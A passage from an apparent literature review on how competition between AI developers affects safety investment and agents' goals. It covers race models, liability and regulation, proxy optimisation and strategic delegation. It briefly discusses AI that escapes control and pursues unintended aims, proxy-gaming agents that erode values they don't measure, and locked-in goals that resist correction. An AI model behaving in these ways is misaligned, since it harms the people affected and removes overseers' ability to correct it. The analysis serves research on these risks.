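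Adding teams usually raises the risk. When teams know each other's capabilities and µ and e are both 1, it rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capabilities and skill matters a lot, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

### Detection and the length of the race

Teams in this model choose once and never see the results. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models pairs of developers who race through many rounds and choose in each one whether to work safely. Developers tend to copy whoever earns more, so successful strategies spread.

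Safe work costs k per round, while unsafe work is free and v times as fast. Each round, the two developers also share a market worth b in proportion to their speed. An unsafe developer gets caught with probability p and then earns nothing from the market that round. The table gives average market earnings per round for k = 1, b = 4 and v = 1.5.

| Developer and rival | Earnings per round | No detection | Detection half the time |
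|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | b/2 − k | 1 | 1 |
| Safe against unsafe | (1 − p)b/(v + 1) + pb − k | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe against safe | (1 − p)vb/(v + 1) | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | (1 − p²)b/2 | 2 | 1.5 |

Whoever finishes first also wins a prize of 10,000, which developers share if they finish together. But a developer that always works unsafely risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

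In a race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the market is worth. Two safe developers each get about 50 per round. Two unsafe ones finish v = 1.5 times as fast, so they each get about 75 per round unless they suffer a setback. Both developers are therefore better off being safe if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/v, or about 33%.

But safe work spreads only if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/(3v), or 78%. Before setbacks, an unsafe developer gets about 150 per round against a safe rival and 75 against an unsafe one. A safe developer gets about 50 against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one. If developers meet both kinds of rival equally often, the unsafe developer earns more unless setbacks destroy over 78% of its earnings. When the chance of a setback is between 33% and 78%, developers end up working unsafely even though they would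 all earn more if they all worked safely.

Even certain detection would lower the 78% threshold only to about 76%, because the unsafe developer loses its market earnings but can still win the prize. Han and colleagues report the same result when a developer caught once also loses its market earnings in later rounds. A regulator that could disqualify unsafe developers from the prize would have much more influence, but their game doesn't include one.

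In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so developers' choices depend on what they earn from the market. If unsafe work is never detected, a safe developer facing an equal mix of safe and unsafe rivals earns an average of 0.8 per round, while an unsafe one earns 2.2. Consistently safe work then spreads only if the chance of a setback is above 64%. If unsafe work is detected half the time, the averages are 1.4 and 1.35, so safe work spreads even without setbacks. Developers that start safe and then copy their rival's last move also discourage unsafe work, especially when detection is rare.

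Developers in a long race can even lower their own payoffs by being too careful. When unsafe work is detected half the time, two unsafe developers earn 1.5 each and two safe ones earn 1, so unsafe work pays better as long as the chance of a setback is below a third. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. This is doubtful advice for a government, because they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. They also examine setbacks that harm other developers, but a government has to consider people outside the race too.

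How often developers work unsafely also depends on who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, 2020) ran the same game on networks in which a few developers have many competitors and most have few. Unsafe work became less common in almost all conditions, whereas arranging the developers in a regular grid made almost no difference.

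### How customers, courts and regulators can raise the floor

Drug companies also gain from being first to market, but they generally don't compete by making their medicines more dangerous. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think the most likely reason is that older industries have to pay for more of the harm they cause (*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, 2019). Customers avoid unsafe products, courts award damages, and regulators set standards. Together these pressures keep safety from falling below a certain level, even when companies race to be first.

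Armstrong and colleagues did not include a legal minimum for safety in their model, but adding one shows how much it could help. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, e is 1, and the law forbids any safety level below 0.7. The second team cannot go below 0.7, so the leader can choose almost 0.9 and still win. The law raises the winner's safety from 0.2 to almost 0.9, well above the minimum, because the leader can use its lead to take extra precautions. This works only if the regulator can measure safety and the law covers every team.

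Askell and colleagues set out several conditions for these pressures to work and doubt that AI companies meet them:

- Customers must be able to tell how safe a product is. They could wait for failures to come to light, but this is a poor strategy if the first serious failure is irreversible.
- The company must know how safe its own product is, which is hard with neural networks that even their builders can't fully interpret.
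- The company must pay for harm to people who never bought the product. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as drivers, for example.
- The damage must be small enough for the company to pay for it, or liability won't deter the worst accidents.
- Regulators must understand the technology and keep up with it, and companies must not be able to escape by moving abroad.

These conditions hold fairly well when a flight-booking agent buys the wrong ticket, because the customer soon notices and complains. They hold poorly when the agent reserves every cheap seat for its customer, because other travellers bear the cost.

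Even with a floor, Askell and colleagues expect racing companies to invest less in safety than a company sure of being first, because speed is worth more to them. This assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they acknowledge may not be true of AI. A company that arrives later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and if that is worth more than being first, there is little reason to race.

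### Putting numbers on the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster laboratories would go if they competed than if they followed a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory always uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, and chooses how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. Safety knowledge accumulates month by month, so a slower laboratory knows more about safety by the time it builds its most dangerous models.

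In the main scenario, three racing laboratories use half their computing power for capability research. The takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If all three followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, that share would fall to 0.06%, the period would lengthen to 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would drop to 5.8%.

Gan attributes the difference to two forces. The hazard externality arises because a catastrophe at one laboratory would ruin all three, but each considers only its own loss and so counts a third of the danger its speed creates. The contest arises because a laboratory that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. This lowers the others' chances, so the laboratories can't all benefit from speeding up.

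Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. A racing laboratory accepts the extra month only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future payoffs, π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. In the main scenario, discounting contributes 0.25% to the right-hand side, the hazard externality adds 0.5%, and the contest adds 7.5%. The total is about 8.3%, whereas a common rule requires V to be only 0.25%.

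| Forces at work | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Removing the contest closes about 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is done before removing the hazard externality, but only 39% of the gap if it is done after. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share of the gap is 65%.

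### How far to trust these numbers

Gan sets κ, the strength of the contest, by assuming that racing laboratories spend 50% on research and finding the value that makes 50% their best choice. The calculation therefore attributes to the contest whatever speed the other forces can't explain. The fitted value is at least plausible, since it implies that a laboratory a year ahead of two equal rivals would win the prize 55% of the time. But Gan did not estimate κ from market data, so the calculation shows only how strong the contest would have to be for 50% to be the best choice.

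The 18 months and the 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed are also inputs, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If that probability is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%.

Below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes 50% the laboratories' best choice, because impatience and the hazard externality would already push them past it. Gan mentions surveys in which AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%. Those estimates don't assume development at full speed, so they aren't directly comparable, but they are low enough that laboratories might race even without a prize. The calculation also fails if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months.

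The near-halt under the common rule is especially doubtful because the model leaves out the money laboratories earn from customers along the way and the harm to people who wait years for better medicines. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the best version would still leave a 47% probability of catastrophe.

The ranking of the policies depends less on the exact figures. If one laboratory alone cut its research to 0.06%, its two rivals would slow only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57%, and this drop is about 27% of the reduction that a common rule achieves. A voluntary promise by all three would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

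Full publication would work much better, slowing the laboratories to the coordinated pace. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each laboratory's research would also advance everyone's AI, so each would bear the full danger of its own work, and the hazard externality would disappear too. Gan notes that in practice laboratories publish late and keep some findings secret, and that foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

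Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each laboratory free to choose its speed. Suppose the audits led every laboratory to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%. Racing laboratories would respond by raising their research share to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. A common rule would lower it to 4.1% with the same safety share.

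A fall of 21 percentage points would still be a very good result for an agreement that does not cover speed. The example is also unrealistic, because research and safety together would use all the computing power and leave none for customers. A company that depends on sales would probably not speed up that much.

### When rivals can slow down together

In Gan's model, laboratories choose one research share and keep to it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment in response to each other. They ask when the firms would hold back without government intervention, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to do in September 2026.

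Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, representing safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed rate g. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous it is to race ahead of the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with "pacing", in which firms that are level at the threshold advance no faster than safety does:

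- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its own plan), and firms can't sustain permanent pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If the danger above the threshold is constant at 0.3, the firms race. If safety research speeds up so that g = 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same danger rules out permanent racing. Faster safety research helps because a firm that waits for it gives up less growth.

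Between the boundaries, whether firms race depends on what each expects the other to do. Two firms facing the same danger may both race because each expects the other to, though each would prefer that both go slowly. In one numerical example, a leader earns slightly less by slowing down while its rival keeps racing (0.3396) than by racing immediately (0.3448).

The firms consider only the danger to their own profits. A risk too small to restrain them could still be far too large for the public, so racing may be harmful in the racing region.

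Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its progress for a time L, it can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. When the danger is moderate, pacing may last only if L is short. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that companies could benefit from letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track their unreleased models.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information raises the risk, but information serves a different purpose in their model. Their teams learn who is ahead and then make a single choice, so a leader who learns that the race is close cuts safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep watching each other, so a firm that abandons restraint can expect its rival to do the same. Monitoring helps in this case because it lets the firms enforce restraint on each other.

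### More rivals, more money and more caution

Companies don't choose how much to spend on safety in either Gan's model or Fudenberg and Koh's. Gan fixes the share spent on safety at 5%, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model safety improves on its own. Their results are therefore mainly about whether rivals speed each other up, and provide little evidence about whether a hurried company becomes careless.

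*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) addresses carelessness more directly. In its model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people, divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety, so AGI is more likely to bring disaster when it arrives.

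When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is one explanation for why company leaders warn about AI while investing billions in it.

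Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on precautions. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources increase the danger. A government that restricted computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few firms.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about one firm acting alone. In their model, if a firm can convince its rivals that it will remain cautious, they slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown this way only if the prize is large enough compared with the rest of a laboratory's value, and in the main scenario they don't respond at all. So the benefit of setting an example depends on how much of the market the winner takes.

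Economic models also differ on how the number of competitors affects the danger. Polborn (2025) found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that adding more makes them less reckless. In the 2026 model, which Polborn co-wrote, adding more firms makes the race more dangerous.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing firms may release AI too early when being first is profitable, but may also wait too long because each hopes to learn from its rivals' experiments. There is therefore more reason to worry about a close rival than about each additional one.

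### What a single number for safety leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues represent safety as a number between 0 and 1, Han and colleagues as a choice between two kinds of work, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as a share of a firm's resources. None of these measures shows which precautions a developer has neglected. Suppose two companies build booking agents that both score 0.8 for safety. One company has cut back on protection against hackers, and the other hasn't checked whether its training rewards the flights travellers want. The two agents would be identical in these models, though only the second company has been careless about its agent's goals.

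Gan comes closest to the subject of goals by interpreting the catastrophe as AI that escapes control and pursues aims its developers never intended. But laboratories in the model don't decide what their AI should pursue. The danger depends on how capable the AI is, how fast it is improving and how much researchers have learned about safety.

Another assumption in the models is that precautions slow a developer down, which may not be true of every part of specifying an agent's goals. A booking agent that understands what travellers want is easier to sell, so a developer in a race might work harder on that than a monopolist would. The same developer would have less reason to check for faults that customers rarely notice, such as a slight preference for hotels that pay commission.

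## Economic theory: how competition affects the goals that agents are given

If customers notice only some of an agent's faults, competition may lead its developer to neglect the others. Economists have long studied similar problems between employers and employees, which they call principal-agent problems. In these, a principal relies on an agent whose aims may differ from its own and whose work it can only partly observe. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes a badly or incompletely defined AI objective as a principal-agent problem.

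The theory applies to two relationships. Customers rely on a developer to build a good product, and the developer relies on the AI agent to do what the product is meant to do. Competition between developers could distort either relationship.

### Rewarding what buyers can see

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect what the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and preferred a fixed salary. In a human case of reward hacking in 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave pupils the answers to state tests to improve her performance rating.

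The main example in their model is a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not how much attention the builder pays to detail. An hour spent on speed takes the builder the same effort as an hour spent on detail. For a fixed fee, the builder will do a reasonable amount of work and is willing to divide it between the two as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on detail, so the builder spends every hour on speed. When careless work is worthless, the homeowner should offer no bonus, even though punctuality is valuable and easy to measure.

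Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why contracts for home renovation rarely reward punctuality, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Commercial work is more standardised, and its buyers can specify and check quality, so a bonus for speed does less harm to quality.

In many jobs, a bonus displaces only some of the unmeasured work. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for each unit of measured effort is

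bonus = B₁ − s · B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of one more unit of measured and unmeasured effort. The amount of unmeasured effort that the agent drops for each extra unit of measured effort is s. If both kinds of effort are worth £1 a unit, the bonus should be 50p when s is a half and nothing when s is one. When s is minus a half, the bonus should be £1.50, because measured effort then brings some extra unmeasured effort with it.

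Customers for AI agents are in the homeowner's position, and developers are in the builder's. Suppose a traveller makes one booking a month. If the agent gets one booking in 20 wrong, the traveller has a 46% chance of seeing at least one mistake in a year. If the agent makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 bookings, the chance of seeing one in a year is about 0.1%. The traveller can compare rival agents on their common mistakes but not on their rare ones, so a developer gains sales mostly by fixing the common ones.

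A homeowner who understands the problem can withdraw the bonus, but nobody can withdraw a market's reward for looking good, because each customer buys whatever looks best. Competition also makes that reward larger. A developer whose agent is slightly slow could lose most of its customers if it has a close rival, but would lose only a few if it were a monopolist.

Holmstrom and Milgrom did not study rival sellers, so this step goes beyond their model. It also depends on the sign of s. Engineers who fix common mistakes have less time to look for rare ones, which makes s positive. But an engineer who works out why the agent misreads requests may fix both kinds at once. Then s could be negative, and competition over visible quality would improve hidden quality too.

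A developer can also organise its staff to protect work that is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the remaining tasks to another, and offer strong incentives only for the easily measured ones. An AI company could follow this advice by setting up a separate team to look for rare failures and not tying that team's pay to sales or release dates. The company would still have to resist cutting the team's budget when a rival catches up.

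### Optimising a goal that leaves something out

Developers face the same difficulty when they decide what an AI agent should optimise. As *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes, economic models like Holmstrom and Milgrom's show how an agent that optimises a measurable proxy can diverge from what its principal wants. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this leaves the principal worse off than having no agent.

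In their model, a designer cares about several attributes of the world, but the agent's proxy objective covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The agent has no reason to protect the omitted attributes, so it will take resources from them whenever this raises its score, however slightly.

Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value of an outcome is the sum of the four levels, and the squares of the levels can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose the levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 and cannot fall below zero.

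| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best outcome | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimisation | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy score | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy works well at first because revenue and engagement quality start so low that the benefit of raising them outweighs the loss of diversity and well-being. Once all four levels reach 5, every further gain in the score does more harm than good. The final 1% of improvement, from 14 to 14.1, eliminates the remaining diversity and well-being.

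Here the floor at zero limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the designer can end up arbitrarily badly off if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and the agent keeps optimising the same proxy indefinitely. The proof also requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. This is true, for example, when each additional unit of an attribute adds less value relative to the resources it uses.

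These assumptions don't fit every product. Developers stop training at some point, and an attribute they forgot may improve along with one they measured. A booking agent that learns to avoid missed connections will probably also save travellers some worry, even if its score doesn't include that.

The designer could prevent the damage by requiring the agent to leave the omitted attributes unchanged. In the example, this would protect diversity and well-being but prevent any improvement, because the system already uses all its resources. Alternatively, the designer could check the results regularly and change the proxy, or switch the agent off when the levels reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revising the proxy regularly brings steady gains if the agent doesn't waste resources and people can react quickly enough.

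The designer can reach the best outcome by combining the two methods. The system would first trade revenue against diversity while engagement quality and well-being are held constant, and then trade engagement quality against well-being. This would require the designer to measure all four attributes at some stage.

The model does not include rival developers, but it suggests how they could make matters worse. Measuring well-being costs money and stopping to revise a goal takes time, so competing developers would be tempted to cut both. Companies competing for revenue also have a reason to keep optimising after the levels reach 5. However, a shortage of time can occasionally help, because a developer that stops early may stop closer to the best outcome.

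### Why nobody writes down the whole goal

A developer could avoid all this by specifying everything that matters. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) calls this ideal a "complete contingent contract", which would cover every situation the agent might meet. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that contracts between people are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be.

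People manage with incomplete contracts because laws, customs and shared expectations fill the gaps. If a retired dentist asks a human travel agent for the cheapest flight to London, the travel agent knows not to claim a student discount. An AI agent whose reward function scores only the price has no such guidance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI that can use these laws, customs and expectations to interpret incomplete instructions. A developer that succeeded could use the result in every product it sells, so competition may encourage this research.

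Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give several reasons why AI goals are incomplete, and each has a parallel in contracts. Designers make mistakes, some valuable things are hard to measure, and engineering is expensive. A hurried developer will probably make more mistakes and do less engineering. But even a monopolist with plenty of time would find it hard to measure a community's well-being, so slowing down would fix only some badly specified goals.

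### Goals that suit the owner and harm other people

Developers also have to decide whose goals an agent should pursue. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish between direct and social alignment. A system is directly aligned if its goals match its operator's, and socially aligned if they match society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

Direct alignment can fail because operators misjudge what they want, convey it badly or use a system that carries it out badly. Korinek and Balwit imagine a man called Ted who builds a program to screen job applications. He leaves race out of the training data to avoid racial bias, but the program uses names, addresses and universities instead and reproduces the bias in past hiring decisions.

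Their example of a social failure is Mark, whose recommendation system successfully increases engagement on a social network but also makes its users more politically polarised. Mark learns about the polarisation but does not change the system.

Competition gives Mark a reason to keep pursuing engagement. If he accepted less engagement to reduce polarisation, his company would bear the cost, while most of the benefit would go to the rest of society. Some users might also leave for a network that had not done the same. Specifying the goal more carefully would not help, because the system already does what Mark wants. Korinek and Balwit therefore argue that social alignment generally requires outside intervention, such as laws or social norms.

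Ted has a better reason to fix his program, but he may not notice the fault. It harms job applicants, who are not his customers and seldom learn why an employer turned them down. If employers choose between programs by how quickly each one produces a shortlist, a rival could take Ted's customers while he is still checking for bias. Competition can therefore weaken direct alignment too, especially when a product's mistakes harm people other than its buyers.

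### Giving an agent a different goal on purpose

An owner may also give an agent a goal that differs from the owner's own, because of how rivals will respond. Economists call this strategic delegation. Vickers explains in *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (2009, a reprint of a 1985 article) that an agent whose preferences differ from the owner's may bring about results that the owner prefers.

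*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models competing firms whose owners care only about profit but hire managers to make the daily decisions. Each owner can reward the manager for sales as well as profit. A manager with a sales bonus behaves as if each unit cost less to produce than it does. The owner of an AI agent could give it the same goal directly.

Suppose two owners, Anna and Ben, sell the same product through agents that decide how much to supply. The price is a − Q, where Q is the total quantity they sell. Each unit costs c to produce, and a − c = 100. An owner whose agent sells q units earns

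profit = (100 − Q) · q

An agent that maximises profit responds to a rival's quantity r by selling (100 − r)/2. If both agents do this, each sells 33.3 units at a price 33.3 above cost, and each owner earns about 1,111.

Now suppose Anna tells her agent to ignore 25 of the cost of each unit. When Ben's agent sells r units, hers now sells (125 − r)/2, which is more than before. Ben's agent still maximises profit, so it reacts to the lower price by selling less. Anna's agent ends up selling 50 units and Ben's sells 25, at a price 25 above cost. Anna earns 1,250 and Ben earns 625.

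With Ben's sales at 25 units, Anna would make more money if her agent cut back to 37.5. But she has her advantage only because her agent will not do this. If it were willing to cut back, Ben's agent would expand until both were selling 33.3 units again.

Ben can do the same. In equilibrium, both owners tell their agents to ignore 20 of the cost, and each agent sells 40 units at a price 20 above cost.

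| Anna's agent | Ben's agent | Anna earns | Ben earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | Maximises profit | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| Ignores 25 of the cost | Maximises profit | 1,250 | 625 |
| Ignores 20 of the cost | Ignores 20 of the cost | 800 | 800 |
| Maximises profit | Ignores 20 of the cost | 711 | 1,244 |

Anna and Ben would both be better off if their agents simply maximised profit, but neither can gain by changing back alone. If Anna alone changed back, her earnings would fall from 800 to 711.

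Their customers benefit, however, because total sales rise from 66.7 to 80 and the price falls by 13.3. By the usual economic measure, customers gain about 978, while the two owners together lose about 622. Society as a whole is therefore better off, even though competition has given both agents goals that their owners don't share.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) found the same pattern with learning software in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*. Each user tells their agent what a unit costs to produce, and the agents play the game repeatedly, adjusting to earlier rounds. A user gains by understating the cost to their own agent, but when both users do it, both are worse off. After rescaling, the profits are the same as Anna's and Ben's. In another of the paper's games, both users are better off when they mislead their agents, and in a third, misleading them leaves both users no better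 or worse off.

### When a distorted goal pays off

Anna's plan works only if Ben's agent responds to it. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts and that owners rarely change them. If Anna could secretly switch her agent back to maximising profit, Ben would have little reason to believe that it was ignoring costs.

Other economists have examined what happens when rivals can't see an agent's goal clearly. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) shows that, in a standard case, a contract gives the owner no such advantage if rivals can't observe it. Katz adds that real contracts typically don't fit this case, and that terms written to motivate an employee may also commit the employee to behaving in a certain way towards rivals. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that even a slight error in what a rival observes can remove the advantage of moving first.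 The agents in Kolumbus and Nisan's model don't need to see each other's goals, because they can react to each other's behaviour over many rounds.

AI makes some of these conditions easier to meet. A company can publish its agent's goals, and a rival can test the agent thousands of times, which is hardly possible with a human manager. But a company can also change an agent's instructions in a minute, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models' training can lag behind its published principles. To convince rivals, a company might have to make its agent's goal difficult to change, which would conflict with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to revise goals regularly. This is probably the most worrying implication of strategic delegation for AI, because a company that had locked in a distorted goal would find it harder to correct a mistake in it.

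The direction of the distortion depends on how firms compete. When firms sell somewhat different products and choose prices instead of quantities, Fershtman and Judd find that owners want less aggressive agents, because a firm that raises its price encourages its rival to do the same. Suppose each firm sells 100 − p + r/2 units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's, and each unit costs 20. If agents maximise profit, they charge 80 and each owner earns 3,600. In equilibrium, the owners instead tell their agents to treat the cost as about 28. The price rises to about 85, which increases each owner's profit to about 3,750 and leaves customers worse off.

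Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, show that this difference disappears if owners have enough control over their agents' goals. The outcome is then the same whether the agents choose prices or quantities. With simple demand and costs, owners have enough control if they can base an agent's goal on the rival's profit as well as their own.

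The distortion also depends on the number of firms. A monopolist has no rivals to influence, so its owner has no strategic reason to distort the agent's goal. Fershtman and Judd prove that the distortion approaches zero as the number of firms grows. In Anna and Ben's market, each owner would tell its agent to ignore 20 of the cost if there were two or three firms, about 15 if there were five, and about 9 if there were ten. Strategic delegation therefore matters mainly in markets with few competitors.

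Distorting goals in this way is also different from being careless. Anna and Ben have to choose their agents' goals precisely, and a developer that did the same would have to specify its agent's goals carefully. Evidence that competition distorts goals is therefore not necessarily evidence that it makes developers careless.

### Faithful agents that get in each other's way

Agents that share their owners' goals exactly can still produce bad results together. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) give the example of two self-driving cars that can take a motorway or a beach road. A car alone on the motorway gets a value of 6, and a car alone on the beach road gets 2. If both take the same route, congestion lowers each car's value by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road.

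Suppose the passengers value the routes as their cars do. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other car does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If one car took the beach road instead, its passenger would get 2 and the other passenger would get 6, an average of 4.

The loss can be much larger. Sourbut and colleagues prove that two agents can share their owners' preferences perfectly and respond perfectly to each other, yet still reach an outcome close to the worst possible. Suppose each agent can gain £1 for its owner by doing something that costs the other owner £100. Both agents will do it, leaving each owner £99 worse off.

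Sourbut and colleagues distinguish failures of control, where an agent doesn't act as its owner would like, from failures of cooperation, where agents don't work well together. Either can arise from conflicting preferences or a lack of ability. In simulations of small random games, owners did better when preferences conflicted less and when agents were more able, and preferences mattered more than ability.

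A developer that specifies its agent's goals more carefully improves control but may do nothing for cooperation. A developer acting alone also has little reason to work on cooperation. When a considerate car takes the beach road, the value to its own passenger falls from 3 to 2, while the value to the other passenger rises from 3 to 6. People who judge a car by their own journeys will prefer the selfish one. If the cars took turns on the motorway, each passenger would get an average of 4, but this would require an agreement between their developers. Sourbut and colleagues don't study how owners choose their agents in response to each other, so their results can't show how often such agreements would emerge.

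### Why customers reward careful developers

Competition also has a strong effect in the other direction, because an agent that misunderstands its principal is a bad product. Kolumbus and Nisan give the example of advertisers who bid for space on a website through an agent that the website supplies. If the agent favors the website over the advertiser, Kolumbus and Nisan expect another company to offer a better one. A website without competitors could keep its biased agent. Competition can therefore protect users from a developer's self-interest as well as its mistakes.

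This protection works best when buyers can judge the agent. A single traveller will probably never see a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 bookings, but a travel company that makes a million bookings a year will see about 100. Like the commercial buyers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's construction example, the company can compare products on qualities that a household can't check. Independent testers could make these comparisons for the public if developers gave them enough access.

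A developer also has a reputation to protect. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that people take better care of an asset when they own it, and they apply this to fast-food restaurants. A franchisee, who runs a restaurant as an independent business, keeps at least 90% of its sales revenue, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically gets no bonus for sales or profit. If the manager were offered a bonus, they could neglect the restaurant's long-term value to earn it, whereas a franchisee who neglected that value would bear much of the cost.

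An AI developer is more like the franchisee, because a scandal next year could drive customers away for years. This gives it a reason to look for rare failures that its present customers can't see. The reason is weaker if the developer expects whoever is first to win the market, as in many models of AI races, or if nobody could trace the failure back to its product. Reputation also gives Mark little reason to reduce polarisation if his users enjoy the network and blame politicians instead.

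### Where care should fall and where it should rise

Together, these theories imply that competition will shift a developer's attention from some parts of an agent's goals to others. The table lists the main predictions, several of which extend models that do not include competition between developers.

| Theory | Where competition should reduce care | Where it should increase care |
|---|---|---|
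| Measured and unmeasured effort | Rare faults, if finding them takes time away from visible features | Common faults, and rare ones that large buyers can count |
| Incomplete proxies | Effects that are expensive to measure, and revision of goals | Effects that the score already includes |
| Incomplete contracts | Situations that take time to anticipate | General understanding of instructions and social norms |
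| Direct and social goals | Harm to people who are not customers | Whatever the operator wants and can check |
| Strategic delegation | Fidelity to the owner's goal, when a few rivals can observe a fixed goal | Precise specification of the goal the owner has chosen |
| Delegation games | Cooperation with other people's agents | Service to the agent's own principal |

To test these predictions, researchers could follow several kinds of fault in the same product before and after a strong rival appeared.

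If the theory of measured effort is right, a booking agent should buy fewer wrong flights after a rival enters the market, but its rare failures should not become less frequent and may become more frequent. It is harder to predict how competition would affect a bias towards hotels that pay commission. A rival could win customers by offering an unbiased agent, but only if travellers could tell that it was unbiased.

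## Experiments with people: racing and delegating

The theories of racing and delegation assume that people respond to incentives in a fairly calculating way. Experimenters can check this by putting people in a small version of the situation and paying them according to what they do. In some experiments participants race each other, and in others they instruct a machine to act for them.

### A race for two pounds

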